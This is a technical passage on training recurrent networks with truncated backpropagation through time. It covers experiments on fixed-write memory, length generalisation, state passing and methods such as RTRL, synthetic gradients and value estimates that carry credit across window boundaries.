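$$H_t = \Lambda_t H_{t-1} + k_t v_t^{\top}, \qquad r_t = q_t^{\top} H_t$$

The diagonal matrix $\Lambda_t$ makes old content decay, at a rate that may differ between rows and may depend on the current input. If we ignore the decay, the retrieved vector is

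$$r_t = \sum_{i \le t} (q_t \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

so each stored value counts in proportion to how well its key matches the query.

Each key combines the current input, the previous input and a clock made of oscillators with periods from 2 to 64 steps. If the word "left" follows the symbol A in the stream, the key stored for "left" includes A as the previous input. When A appears again, a query for whatever followed A retrieves "left". A query can also use the clock to retrieve what arrived at a certain time. The value stores the current and previous inputs, so a retrieval returns the pair.

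Fixed random projections produce the keys and values, giving different inputs nearly perpendicular keys. Training adjusts the query, the decay and the strength of a separate tracking vector. This vector handles tasks in which the order of operations matters, such as following a ball under cups as someone swaps them.

Elsayed and colleagues first measured how much the untrained networks remembered. They ran each network through short sequences, added up to 500 waiting steps, and then fitted a linear readout to the final state. On most of ten small tasks, including recalling which symbol followed another and which symbol had appeared at a given position, SRM retained more usable information than the other recurrent networks. The readout failed for every network on cup swapping and addition modulo 3, but SRM learned both once training could adjust its query, decay and tracking strength. With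 one-step training, SRM matched or outperformed every other network on all ten tasks.

SRM also did nearly as well with one-step gradients as with exact ones. But the write was fixed in both cases, so the comparison measures only how much truncating the gradient hurts the learning of decay and tracking. A network trained with full credit for its writes might have stored something more useful.

### Gradients for writes and for decay

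The query's gradient is exact because the query acts only on the current memory, but the decay's gradient is inexact because earlier decay rates also shaped what that memory contains. Elsayed and colleagues trained the query and readout with everything else frozen. For each group of parameters, they measured the cosine similarity between the one-step gradient and the sum of the earlier terms that truncation omits. They did not use the full gradient for the comparison because it includes the one-step term and would overstate the agreement.

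The cosine was rarely negative for the decay parameters, and it was consistently high for the input-independent part of the decay. It stayed near zero for the key and value projections and was sometimes negative. The cosines for constant offsets in the keys and values, which SRM normally fixes at zero, varied widely between runs and were sometimes strongly negative, even after the readout had improved.

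To see what these cosines mean for training, write $a$ for the one-step gradient and $b$ for the omitted terms. A small update of size $\eta$ along $-a$ changes the loss by about

$$-\eta\left(\|a\|^2 + a\cdot b\right)$$

When $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, the update improves what the network writes at the current step but has no first-order effect on how well it writes earlier inputs. When they point in opposite directions and $b$ is longer than $a$, the update raises the loss, as happens in the influence-balancing task.

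The equations suggest why decay and writing differ. If a row keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its content at each step, an item of size $c$ shrinks to $\lambda^n c$ after $n$ steps. The exact derivative with respect to $\lambda$ is $n\lambda^{n-1}c$, and the one-step derivative is $\lambda^{n-1}c$. Truncation makes the gradient $n$ times too small but leaves its sign unchanged. If slower forgetting at the last step would have helped, it would usually have helped at the earlier ones too. (With several items in the same row, the effects can conflict.)

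For the write, suppose that the stored value is simply $v_i = V x_i$, and let $e$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the retrieved vector. Then, again ignoring decay,

$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial V} = \sum_{i\le t} (q_t\cdot k_i)\, e\, x_i^{\top}$$

The one-step gradient contains only the term for the current input $x_t$, which in a recall task is the question. It omits the terms for earlier inputs, including the one the network has to remember. The overlap between the current term and an earlier one is proportional to $x_t\cdot x_i$. If the two inputs are perpendicular, the overlap is zero, and learning how to store the question doesn't help the network learn how to store the answer. The gradient for a constant offset added to every value lacks the factor $x_i$, so the overlap between its current term and an earlier one can have either sign, depending on how the query matches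 the two keys. This fits the erratic results for the offsets.

In a further experiment, Elsayed and colleagues let training change the write by making the key projection trainable, then the value projection, then both, and finally both plus the offsets. The network saw a nine-step sequence and had to recall its first symbol. The frozen version had the highest recall, and its advantage mattered most with large alphabets of up to 512 symbols, where the symbols have to share limited space in the state. The trainable versions had the same state size and initialization scheme, so they could have matched the frozen version if training had left the write unchanged, but one-step training made the write worse.

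### A maze with the reward at the end

The same researchers tested whether a fixed write is enough when the only feedback is a reward. In their T-maze, an agent sees several pairs, each consisting of a symbol and a direction, one item at a time. After a delay of ten steps it reaches a junction and sees one of the symbols again. Turning in the direction that was paired with that symbol earns a reward of $+1$, and turning the other way earns $-1$. The comparison network is a recurrent trace unit (RTU), whose state decays and oscillates at rates that do not depend on the input. Both networks solved the task with one pair. With more pairs, their success rates over the final tenth of training were:

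| Pairs to remember | SRM | RTU |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.996 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.63 |

Guessing gives 0.5. Elsayed and colleagues attribute the gap to how the pairs are stored. SRM stores each direction under an address that includes the preceding symbol, so the reward only has to train the query. The reward comes many steps after the agent stores the pairs but immediately after it reads them and turns, so credit reaches the read at once. The task is therefore difficult mainly for a network that has to learn to link each direction to its symbol while storing the pairs.

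Two details complicate the result. First, the agent has an input layer in front of its memory. Elsayed and colleagues froze the corresponding layer in their diagnostic tasks but do not describe freezing it for the maze, so rewards may have changed the input to the fixed projections. Second, the training algorithm keeps eligibility traces, which are fading sums of recent gradients that let a reward adjust computations from a few steps earlier. Each gradient's weight in the sum halves about every three steps, so little of a gradient from before the delay would remain when the agent reaches the junction. The recall experiment with frozen writes avoids both complications.

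The fixed write also suits the maze because SRM's designers made it record which item preceded which. When Elsayed and colleagues removed the previous input from the keys and values, SRM could no longer recall neighbouring symbols. Without the clock, it could no longer recall a symbol by position. A memory can be very useful later even if no training signal shaped its contents, as long as the fixed rule stores the relevant information and an address for finding it. The designers therefore had to anticipate what kinds of question would come up.

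### Crowding and erasure

A write rule that stores everything eventually fills the memory, and SRM writes at every step, including steps that carry nothing worth keeping. If keys were random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions, two of them would typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$. Retrieving one item from among $n$ others would then add interference of about $\sqrt{n/d}$ times the item's size, assuming values of equal size and random direction. With 64 dimensions, four other items would add interference a quarter as large as the signal, and 64 others would add interference as large as the signal.

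The design cannot learn to erase selectively, because only later losses show whether an item was safe to erase. Decay removes old content by row, so it cannot remove just one useless item. Elsayed and colleagues list bounded capacity, the lack of learned erasing and the small scale of their experiments among the limitations of their work.

Width therefore matters in a standard test of associative recall. With four pairs in a 64-step sequence, SRM's accuracy rose from 22.5 per cent at width 32 to 99.1 per cent at width 128. With eight pairs in 128 steps, it rose from 12.4 to 96.9 per cent. The best competing network that used similar compute reached 92.4 per cent on the first task and 62.3 per cent on the second at the largest size. The researchers had to reduce the alphabet from the usual 8,192 symbols to 256 to get meaningful results from any of these networks in the streaming setting.

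They also trained language models with about 13 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, updating after every byte. After 20 million bytes, SRM's loss was 0.82, compared with 0.89 for the next best network. The stories it generated were mostly grammatical within a sentence, but characters, pronouns and events were not consistent from one sentence to the next. All the language models used one-step training, so the experiment does not measure how much full credit would have improved them.

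### Linear networks with and without temporal credit

In *Online learning of long-range dependencies*, Zucchet, Meier and colleagues (2023) directly compare training with and without credit through time. They used layers of linear recurrent units, in which each component of the state decays and oscillates independently, with nonlinear processing between layers. The weakest training rule ignored all influence through earlier states, and a second traced that influence back one step. Their own method computed the exact gradient forwards in time within each layer but omitted some influences between layers. Full BPTT served as the upper limit.

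In the copy task, the network had to reproduce a sequence of 50 random bit patterns. The other two tasks had sequences of over 1,000 steps. In sequential CIFAR, the network had to classify colour images from their pixels in order, and in ListOps it had to evaluate nested operations on lists of numbers.

| Training rule | Copy | Sequential CIFAR | ListOps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit through time | 64.9% | 54.8% | 32.1% |
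| One step back | 71.4% | not tested | not tested |
| Forward-running method | 98.6% | 68.3% | 35.0% |
| Full BPTT | 100% | 79.2% | 39.1% |

Guessing gives 50 per cent on the copy task and about 10 per cent on sequential CIFAR, so the networks used some of what their states retained even without credit through time. The form of the recurrence also mattered a great deal. Densely connected tanh networks stayed at chance on the copy task even with full BPTT, while linear recurrent units scored higher without any credit through time.

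Still, networks trained without this credit scored 35 percentage points lower on the copy task and 24 lower on sequential CIFAR. Training also changed these networks' writes in response to the immediate loss, so they were not reservoirs. Zucchet and colleagues did not test frozen writes, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the harm of poorly trained writes and how much from the benefit of well-trained ones.

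The copy task also required the networks to learn how long to remember. Zucchet and colleagues chose initial decay rates so that few components would retain information for long. In a shorter version of the task, they found that full BPTT solved it mainly by making components that already decayed slowly, especially in the first layer, retain information almost perfectly. Elsayed and colleagues started most of their memories with slow decay, which left less for training to change. This is probably part of why one-step gradients worked so much better for them.

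When layers are stacked, what a lower layer reads from its memory becomes the input that the layer above stores. The lower layer's one-step gradient is then no longer exact, because its query can affect losses many steps later through the upper layer's memory. Elsayed and colleagues measured a related error in a four-layer SRM, using gradients that were exact within each layer but omitted influences across layers. These gradients matched full BPTT in the top layer, but in the bottom layer their cosine similarity with the true gradient was about 0.2. Training therefore leaves what is stored unchanged only where both the write maps and their inputs are fixed.

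## Rules learned inside a window that work beyond it

A recurrent network applies the same parameters at every step, so a way of storing and retrieving information that it learns over short gaps can also work over long ones. Most quotations in written text close within a few dozen characters, so a window of 100 steps often contains both quotation marks, and credit can flow from the closing mark back to the opening one. From such cases, a network can learn to switch on one component of its state when a quotation opens and leave it on until the quotation closes. The same rule works for a quotation of 400 characters, although no credit travels that far. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) found LSTM cells that tracked quotes or brackets, and others that tracked line length, in networks that predict text one character at a time.

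Breadcrumbs have to be useful along the way, and a reservoir's writes are fixed in advance. Here the stored information can be useless until the end, and training shapes the write. In exchange, the data must contain the same dependency at lengths that fit inside a window. (An agent that learns to use its own notes within one session might carry the habit into later sessions in the same way.)

### Holding a bit for 10 steps or 1,000

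An LSTM's gates make such a rule easy to express. One number in the cell state changes by

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,g_t$$

where $g_t$ is new content, and the forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ lie between 0 and 1. To hold a bit, the network opens the input gate when the bit arrives. It then keeps the input gate closed and the forget gate close to 1. If the forget gate stays at $f$, the cell retains a fraction $f^n$ of the stored value after $n$ steps.

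| Forget gate | Retained after 10 steps | Retained after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 90% |

A network that trains only on gaps of 10 steps gains little from raising its forget gate above 0.99. The cell loses about a tenth of its value over the gap, and the output weights can make up for that by multiplying by 1.1. Over 1,000 steps, the same cell keeps only about one part in 23,000. Raising the gate helps more when the training gaps vary in length, because no single multiplier is right for both 2 steps and 50 unless the gate is very close to 1.

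The network can also restore the value at every step. A unit that updates itself by $h \leftarrow \tanh(2h)$ moves towards 0.96 from any positive start and towards −0.96 from any negative one. The unit corrects small errors before they add up, so it can hold the bit for 1,000 steps as easily as for 10.

Neither solution works past the window if it depends on the number of steps since the window began, on the rest of the state staying within the range seen in training, or on the inputs in a long gap resembling those in a short one. For example, an unfamiliar input at step 600 that opens the input gate will overwrite the bit. Training on short windows that start from a reset state doesn't test for these failures beyond the window's length, so a network that holds a bit for 10 steps might not hold it for 1,000.

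### Counting past the window

Ollivier, Tallec and Charpiat (2015), in *Training recurrent networks online without backtracking*, tested a rule that should extend well beyond the window. Their network read a stream of strings, each made of $n$ a's, a line break, $n$ b's and another line break, with $n$ chosen at random from 1 to 32. To predict where the b's end, the network has to know how many a's came before them. The windows were 15 steps long. A whole string takes $2n+2$ characters, so it can fit inside a window only if $n$ is 6 or less, as it is in fewer than a fifth of the strings.

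Choosing $n$ takes 5 bits and the average string has 35 characters, so a perfect predictor has a loss of 0.14 bits per character. A predictor that treats the two counts as independent has twice that loss, 0.29. The truncated network ended closer to 0.29, and its loss rose slightly late in training. Ollivier and colleagues presume that it still learned the strings with small $n$. If so, what it learned did not extend to longer strings. The same kind of network mostly learned the task when they trained it with an unbiased estimate of the full gradient, so its architecture did not prevent it from learning. On synthetic music and Shakespeare's works, truncated training did about as well as training with exact gradients.

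Gated networks gave a different result on the same strings. *Unbiased Online Recurrent Optimization* (2017) compares LSTMs with gated recurrent units (GRUs), a simpler design, and gives the loss in bits per character over the last 100,000 characters of training:

| Training | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| Window of 1 step | 0.178 | 0.231 |
| Window of 2 steps | 0.149 | 0.285 |
| Window of 16 steps | 0.144 | 0.207 |
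| Unbiased estimate of the full gradient | 0.147 | 0.155 |

An LSTM trained with windows of 16 steps predicted strings of up to 66 characters almost perfectly, so truncated training can produce a working counter. But the result is weak evidence that the network learned to count from complete short strings, because training with two-step windows, which are too short to hold any complete string, worked nearly as well.

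Counting the a's also improves predictions before the first b appears, so the count is partly a breadcrumb. After $k$ a's, the chance that the line break comes next is $1/(33-k)$, which rises from 1 in 32 to certainty. The LSTM's additive cell state also makes counting easy, whereas a GRU's state is a weighted average of old and new content and cannot grow with the count. That may be why truncation hurt the GRU so much more, although the GRU did learn the task with unbiased gradients.

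A second task in the same paper has no short cases to learn from. Random characters appear between brackets, other random characters follow, and then the bracketed characters repeat. With four-step windows, which are shorter than the gap, the LSTM stayed near the best score possible without memory. The GRU kept improving, but slowly.

### Lengthening the task step by step

Other researchers deliberately gave the network short cases. In *Approximating Real-Time Recurrent Learning with Random Kronecker Factors* (2018), they trained it to copy strings of random bits, starting with a single bit and adding another each time the error became small enough. They also mixed in strings up to five bits shorter to push the network towards a general method. Truncated BPTT still did not learn dependencies longer than its window.

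The window was not always the limit, though. *Optimal Kronecker-Sum Approximation of Real Time Recurrent Learning* (2019) reports that truncated BPTT with windows of 50 and 80 steps learned to copy strings of up to 33 bits. Reading and repeating 33 bits takes 67 steps, so the whole task fitted inside the longer window. An approximation of the full gradient reached 42 bits. Copying is a demanding test of whether a rule learned inside the window works beyond it, because a longer string needs more room in the state as well as more time, so a method that stores 33 bits may not store 34.

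Holding a single item for longer avoids that difficulty, but the network still has to learn the short version first. *From Eye-blinks to State Construction* (2020) presents a set of tests modelled on animal conditioning. In one, an LSTM with a 40-step window failed to accurately predict an event that came an average of 30 steps after its signal. Most of the relevant credit could have reached the signal, but the network still did not learn the rule.

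*Understanding and Controlling Memory in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) describes a network that sees images and has to report one of them after a delay. When the researchers trained it on the full task, it always gave the empty answer, and further training did not help. It could learn the task with short delays, so they started with delays of at most 6 steps and gradually lengthened them. They did not rely on the short-delay solution to extend to longer delays by itself.

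### Speech networks that depended on the reset

Tang and Glass directly tested whether a network trained in short windows can keep working beyond them. Their LSTMs processed about 80 hours of people reading from the Wall Street Journal and labelled each frame, a brief slice of sound. The labels were subphonetic states, which are parts of a single speech sound, in one set of experiments and whole words in another.

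During training, the network started from a reset state, read a window of 40 frames and predicted one label. Tang and Glass then tested it both with a fresh 40-frame window for every prediction, as in training, and with one state that ran continuously through the recording. They repeated this with networks trained to label several consecutive frames per window. The table shows the percentage of frames each network labelled wrongly.

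| Predictions per training window | Subphonetic states, reset | Subphonetic states, continuous | Words, reset | Words, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.3 | 80.3 | 31.7 | 57.0 |
| 5 | 31.3 | 80.2 | 31.8 | 45.9 |
| 10 | 31.7 | 46.8 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| 15 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 32.3 | 30.9 |

With one prediction per window, the network always made its prediction at the same distance from the reset. Training did not require its state to be usable one step later, and when the state continued without a reset, most of its predictions were wrong. With fifteen predictions per window, the same output weights have to work at 15 successive distances from the reset. The easiest solution is probably a rule that ignores the distance, and such a rule also works in the middle of a long recording. The window stayed short throughout, so the improvement came from training the network on more predictions within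 it.

Tang and Glass also measured how strongly the input from 20 frames earlier affected a prediction. The influence was much closer to zero in the network trained in windows than in one trained on continuous recordings, and they conclude that the window-trained network behaves like a function of a fixed number of recent frames. That description can only hold after a reset, because a network that ignored everything older than 40 frames would have produced the same outputs in both tests.

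The damage also depended on the labels. For phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, a network with one prediction per 40-frame window had similar errors in both tests, 11.5 and 11.2 per cent. With 30-frame windows, the errors were 12.9 and 22.0 per cent. A network may therefore pass the test on one task and fail it on another, even with the same architecture and kind of training.

A network can run beyond its training window without harm and still not use older information. For subphonetic states, the continuous state brought no benefit even with 15 predictions, and a network trained on continuous recordings did better, at 28.6 per cent. For words, the continuous state lowered the error from 32.3 to 30.9 per cent, slightly below the 31.5 per cent that the continuously trained network reached. Words span more frames, so the network plausibly used sound from further back than the 40 frames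 it was trained on.

### Training from states the network will meet

Language models depend on the reset in a similar way. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, by Ricardo Buitrago Ruiz and Albert Gu, examines modern recurrent models such as Mamba-2. The published Mamba-2 models were trained on passages of 2,048 tokens, always starting from a state of zeros, and their predictions get much worse on longer texts. In the smallest model, the spread of values in the state is almost twice as large at token 8,192 as at token 2,048. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu propose that the models fail because long texts produce states that never occurred in training.

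More training from a reset state can make a model worse at handling texts longer than its training passages. One small model, trained on passages of 1,024 tokens, handled longer texts at first and began to fail only after training on more than 7.5 times the data that a standard rule recommends for its size. Ruiz and Gu interpret this as overfitting to the limited set of states that short passages produce.

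They tested the explanation by training published models for another 100 steps, about 0.02 per cent of the original training, and changing only the starting state. The first version filled the state with random noise. The second used noise with the same mean and variance as the states the model reaches at the end of a passage. The third, state passing, started each passage from the final state of an unrelated one, with a reset to zero 10 per cent of the time. The fourth was truncated BPTT with carried state. The table shows the effect on predictions for texts of up to 32,000 tokens.

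| Starting state | 370 million parameters | 780 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | slight improvement | still fails | still fails |
| Matched noise | large improvement | large improvement | still fails |
| State from an unrelated text | works | works | works |
| State from the preceding chunk | works | works | works |

Training worked better when the starting states were closer to those that occur in long texts. With 500 steps of state passing, the models' predictions remained stable up to 128,000 tokens.

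An earlier result with video-game simulators supports the same conclusion. In *Recurrent Environment Simulators* (2017), memory limits restricted backpropagation to 20 steps. Splitting a longer sequence into windows of 15 steps and carrying the state between them still made long-term predictions more accurate, dramatically so in the game Riverraid, though it sometimes made short-term predictions worse.

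State passing did about as well as truncated BPTT, so the stable predictions are only limited evidence of memory. The state from an unrelated text contains nothing that helps predict the new one, so this method trains a model more to tolerate an old state than to use it. After this training, distant tokens had less influence on the models' predictions than before. A model could keep its loss low on a text of 128,000 tokens by using only the most recent part.

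Ruiz and Gu therefore also tested tasks that require distant information. In passkey retrieval, the model must find a five-digit number in long filler text and repeat it at the end. They fine-tuned Mamba-2 for 1,000 steps on texts of 2,048 tokens, starting from matched noise. The 780-million-parameter model then retrieved the number perfectly from texts of 256,000 tokens, about 125 times the training length. Models trained from matched noise could handle texts at least twice as long as models fine-tuned the ordinary way.

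This is close to the ideal case for a rule learned inside a window. Credit could flow from the answer back to where the number was stored within 2,048 tokens, and the same way of storing and retrieving it then worked over a far longer gap. The task also meets the conditions unusually well, because the filler repeats the same few sentences about grass, sky and sun, so a longer gap contains nothing new, and no second number competes for space.

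The results were less complete on harder tasks. On BABILong, which asks questions about facts scattered through long texts, both state passing and truncated BPTT clearly improved a model trained only on 2,048 tokens, and it performed reasonably on texts of up to 256,000 tokens. For copying, Ruiz and Gu trained a small model from scratch on sequences of 50 to 100 tokens and tested it on sequences of 300. State passing raised accuracy only from 27 to 47 per cent. Starting states can prepare a model for a longer gap, but they don't increase how much it can store.

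### How far back older language models looked

LSTMs trained with truncated BPTT were the standard language models before transformers. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) measured how much earlier text such a model used in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*. Its training windows were about 70 tokens long. At test time they gave it only the most recent tokens and checked how much worse its predictions became. Perplexity was within about 1 per cent of its value with unlimited context once the model had 150 tokens on the Penn Treebank and 250 on Wikitext-2. The model was thus using text from as far back as two to three and a half training windows.

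Changing the truncation length in training altered the model's overall accuracy but barely changed how its predictions depended on the amount of context. If the window had set a hard limit on how much context the model could use, that dependence should have shifted with the window's length.

The model retained only vague information from the distant text. When Khandelwal and colleagues shuffled all words more than 50 tokens back, its predictions were no worse. Replacing those words with random text made the predictions worse, so the model was using roughly which words had occurred but not their order. The researchers also tested how well it predicted words whose only earlier occurrences were more than 50 tokens back. Deleting only those occurrences raised perplexity by 2 per cent, while deleting all of the distant text raised it by 12 per cent. The model apparently relied on the general topic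 instead of the earlier occurrences of the word.

These results confirm that useful information, such as the topic of a text, crosses the edge of a window in ordinary language models, but they give little evidence that the models carry it across using a learned rule for holding specific facts. An external cache, which let the model look up words from its recent history, helped most with words that the model could only have copied from far back.

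### When weight updates carry the answer

A falling training loss can suggest that a network remembers something across windows when it doesn't. *Problems with BPTT for long sequence classification*, a post on Patryk Chrabaszcz's website, demonstrates this with a task that no network can solve. Each of 32 random sequences of 10,000 steps appears twice in the data, once with the label 0 and once with the label 1, so the inputs contain no information about the label. The network has 512 units and trains in windows of 10 steps, carrying its hidden state from one window to the next. Each copy of a sequence starts from its own random hidden state.

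The network nevertheless learned to classify the sequences correctly during training. When Chrabaszcz then ran the same sequences through it without updating the weights, its predictions were no better than chance.

The random starting states explain the result, because they leave traces that distinguish the two copies of each sequence. Every window of a sequence has the same label. In the first few windows of a pass through the data, the updates adjust the weights to link each trace to its label, and the network can use that link in all the later windows. The hidden state therefore carries only the sequence's identity from window to window, not its label. The next pass begins with new random states, so the network has to learn the links again, and over several passes it gets very quick at this.

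Starting from zeros doesn't prevent this if the sequences differ, because their inputs soon give each one a recognisable state. Chrabaszcz first noticed the problem with real recordings more than 100,000 steps long, thousands of training examples and windows of 1,000 steps. The evidence is one informal experiment, but the mechanism is simple, and it is easy to check for the problem by freezing the weights and measuring the loss again, preferably on new sequences.

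Tang and Glass measured error rates on recordings that the networks had not trained on, and Ruiz and Gu tested their models on separate validation texts. The losses for the strings of a's and b's, however, come from networks that were still updating their weights as they read. Each string has a new random count and the learning rate shrank over time, so the updates probably carried little information about the answer, but only a run with frozen weights could rule out that they helped.

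## Methods that carry credit back across a boundary

The networks described so far learned what they could with the cut in place. When that isn't enough, engineers can restore some of the missing credit without backpropagating through the whole sequence. Random truncation with compensation lets the gradient through some of the time. Other methods work even if every backward pass stops at the edge of its window, because they carry credit by other means, such as a running derivative or a learned prediction. If a developer made the cut on purpose, any of these methods causes a credit leak, which means that credit from later losses or rewards reaches a write that the developer meant to shield from it.

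### A derivative that travels forward

Real-time recurrent learning (RTRL), which Williams and Zipser published in 1989, computes the exact gradient without going backwards through time. Alongside the hidden state, it stores the derivative of that state with respect to the parameters, $S_t = dh_t/d\theta$. It updates this derivative at every step with the recursion from which BPTT also starts:

$$S_t = J_t + B_t S_{t-1}$$

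The gradient of the loss at step $t$ is then $g_t S_t$. Since $S_t$ includes the effect of the parameters through all earlier states, the network can discard its past inputs and states. Setting $S_{t-1}$ to zero at every step gives truncated BPTT with a one-step window.

In the small network $h_t = w\,h_{t-1} + u\,x_t$, a cut after step 2 left $u$ with no gradient. RTRL would carry one extra number across the boundary with $h_2$, the derivative of $h_2$ with respect to $u$, which is $w$. Steps 3 and 4 each multiply it by $w$, which gives $w^3$, the exact derivative of $h_4$ with respect to $u$ that the cut had removed.

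A stop-gradient on the hidden state doesn't prevent credit from crossing the boundary, because $S_t$ carries the derivative forward as ordinary data. To enforce the cut, a developer also has to reset $S_t$ to zero at the boundary.

RTRL needs a lot of memory and computation because $S_t$ has an entry for every pair of a state component and a parameter. A fully connected network with $n$ hidden units has about $n^2$ parameters, so RTRL has to store about $n^3$ numbers and perform about $n^4$ operations per step, according to Javed and colleagues. With 1,000 units, that is a billion numbers and a trillion operations. BPTT needs less memory and computation for any sequence shorter than about $n^2$ steps, which is a million steps for a network of this size.

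Tracking $S_t$ takes far less computation and memory if each component of the state depends only on the input and its own past. Every parameter then affects a single component, so $S_t$ needs only one number per parameter. The columnar networks of Javed and colleagues work this way, and learning takes computation proportional to the number of parameters. However, no component can use information stored in another. Javed and colleagues recover some of this ability by training one group of components, freezing it, and then training the next group with the first group's outputs as inputs.

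Elelimy, White and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning*, give up less. They start from the fact that almost any densely connected linear recurrence is equivalent to a set of independent components that decay and oscillate. Their recurrent trace units, which served as the comparison network in the T-maze, represent each such component by two real numbers. A component that only decays shows how little RTRL has to carry. If $h_t = \lambda h_{t-1} + x_t$, the derivative $e_t = dh_t/d\lambda$ follows

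$$e_t = h_{t-1} + \lambda e_{t-1}$$

so one additional number is enough to train the decay rate with credit from any distance. For the full units, the cost still grows only linearly with the size of the state. On reinforcement learning tasks in which the agent sees only part of its environment, trace units did as well as or better than gated recurrent units, with much less computation.

The running derivative is exact only while the parameters stay fixed. Training changes them, so the older contributions to $S_t$ were computed with outdated parameters. Elelimy and colleagues note that RTRL is nevertheless known to converge with small learning rates. Elsayed and colleagues point out that the more efficient forms also lose their exactness when layers are stacked. An approximate derivative can still carry credit across an intended cut, so these errors don't make RTRL safe to use there.

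### Predicting the gradient from later windows

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, predict the gradient that truncation drops at the end of a window. A small network $M$ receives the state $h_T$ at the boundary and estimates the derivative of all later losses with respect to that state. The backward pass starts from this estimate, called a synthetic gradient, and continues through the window as usual.

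The next window supplies the training data for $M$. Its backward pass can compute how its losses depend on the state it received, a result that ordinary truncation never uses. With windows of $k$ steps, $M(h_T)$ is trained towards the target

$$\sum_{\tau=T+1}^{T+k} \frac{\partial \ell_\tau}{\partial h_T} \;+\; M(h_{T+k})\,\frac{\partial h_{T+k}}{\partial h_T}$$

The sum is the real gradient from the next window. The last term uses the prediction at the following boundary to stand in for everything after it. This is a form of bootstrapping, which uses a learned estimate of later loss or reward in place of the actual outcome. As $M$ improves at one boundary, its targets at the previous boundary also improve, so credit can gradually spread back over many windows.

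Even a crude $M$ can undo the cut. In the write-and-read example with $r$ fixed at 1, the missing credit for the write $w$ is $w-3$. Suppose $M$ is a single number $c$ that does not depend on the state. Window 2 moves $c$ towards $w-3$, and window 1 moves $w$ in the direction opposite to $(w-1)+c$. Both stop changing only at $c=-1$ and $w=2$, which is the full-credit solution. Inspecting the gradient path between the two windows would not reveal this, because window 2's loss reaches the write only through the stored value of $c$.

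Jaderberg and colleagues tested the method on two copying tasks with very short windows. An LSTM repeats a string of characters once in Copy and a given number of times in Repeat Copy. They lengthened the task each time the network solved it. The table shows the longest episode solved, in steps.

| Window | Copy, truncated | Copy, synthetic gradients | Repeat Copy, truncated | Repeat Copy, synthetic gradients | Repeat Copy, with extra task |
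|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 7 | 16 | 7 | 39 | 39 |
| 3 steps | 8 | 14 | 5 | 33 | 59 |
| 4 steps | 10 | 18 | 19 | 39 | 67 |
| 5 steps | 8 | 18 | 23 | 59 | 59 |

In the last column, the LSTM was also trained to predict the synthetic gradient it would produce one window later, which helps long-range information travel back. As with random truncation, the gain was smaller on ordinary text. On the Penn Treebank, a window of 5 steps with synthetic gradients and this extra prediction task gave 1.35 bits per character, the same as plain truncation with 20 steps.

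Another of their experiments more closely resembles a writer and a reader of notes. Network A receives images of digits and outputs the number of odd ones it has received. Network B runs only once for every four digits, receives a message from A, and must output how many of the last 16 digits were 3s. A's own task doesn't require it to distinguish a 3 from a 5. When no gradient passed from B to A, B performed poorly. With synthetic gradients, A learned to send useful messages, and B became about as accurate as it was with full backpropagation through both networks.

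Jaderberg and colleagues describe the extra computation as negligible, and the method needs memory for only one more step of the recurrent network. However, the predicted gradient can be wrong. In *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces*, Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017) prove convergence for linear and deep linear models. They also found that feed-forward networks trained with synthetic gradients had drastically different internal representations from those trained ordinarily. A network that receives later credit this way may therefore store information differently from one trained with the true gradient.

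### Later reward through a value estimate

Reinforcement learning can credit an earlier action for a later reward without a derivative connecting the two. Training raises the probability that the agent's policy assigns to an action if the return that followed it (the sum of later rewards) was higher than expected, and lowers that probability if the return was lower. If the return includes rewards from later windows, those rewards train earlier actions even with a stop-gradient on the hidden state between windows.

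Those rewards may not have arrived when training updates the first window. The usual solution is a value estimate $V$, which a network learns in order to predict future reward from the current state. For a window that ends at step $k$, the return from step $t$ is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-t} r_k + \gamma^{k-t+1}\, V(s_{k+1})$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s_{k+1}$ is the state just after the window. The last term bootstraps, since it stands in for all later rewards.

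Suppose an agent can spend the end of window 1 either storing a record or finishing other work. Finishing the other work earns a reward of 1 immediately. Storing the record earns nothing in window 1 but makes a reward of 3 possible in window 2. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9.

| Action in window 1 | Reward in window 1 | Reward in window 2 | Return without $V$ | Return with an accurate $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
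| Finish other work | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Store the record | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.7 |

Adding $V$ shifts training from favouring the other work to favouring the record, and this can happen quickly. Suppose $V$ starts at zero and moves halfway towards the observed reward each time window 2 runs. After one run with the record in place, $V$ for that state is 1.5. The return for storing the record is then 1.35, which already exceeds 1.

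A synthetic gradient indicates how each component of the state should change, while a value estimate only gives the state a score. An agent using a value estimate therefore has to try both actions to find out which leads to the better score. But Jaderberg and colleagues point out that differentiating a value estimate with respect to the state is a way to obtain a synthetic gradient.

OpenAI Five, a system that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in 2019, combined very short gradient windows with very distant rewards. According to Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the system chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times per game. Its memory was an LSTM trained with windows of 16 steps, about two seconds of play. The researchers measured the reach of reward by the horizon

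$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where $T$ is the duration of a step. At that distance, a reward counts for about 37 per cent of its full value. They raised the horizon from 60 to 840 seconds during training, so in the end it spanned nearly 400 gradient windows.

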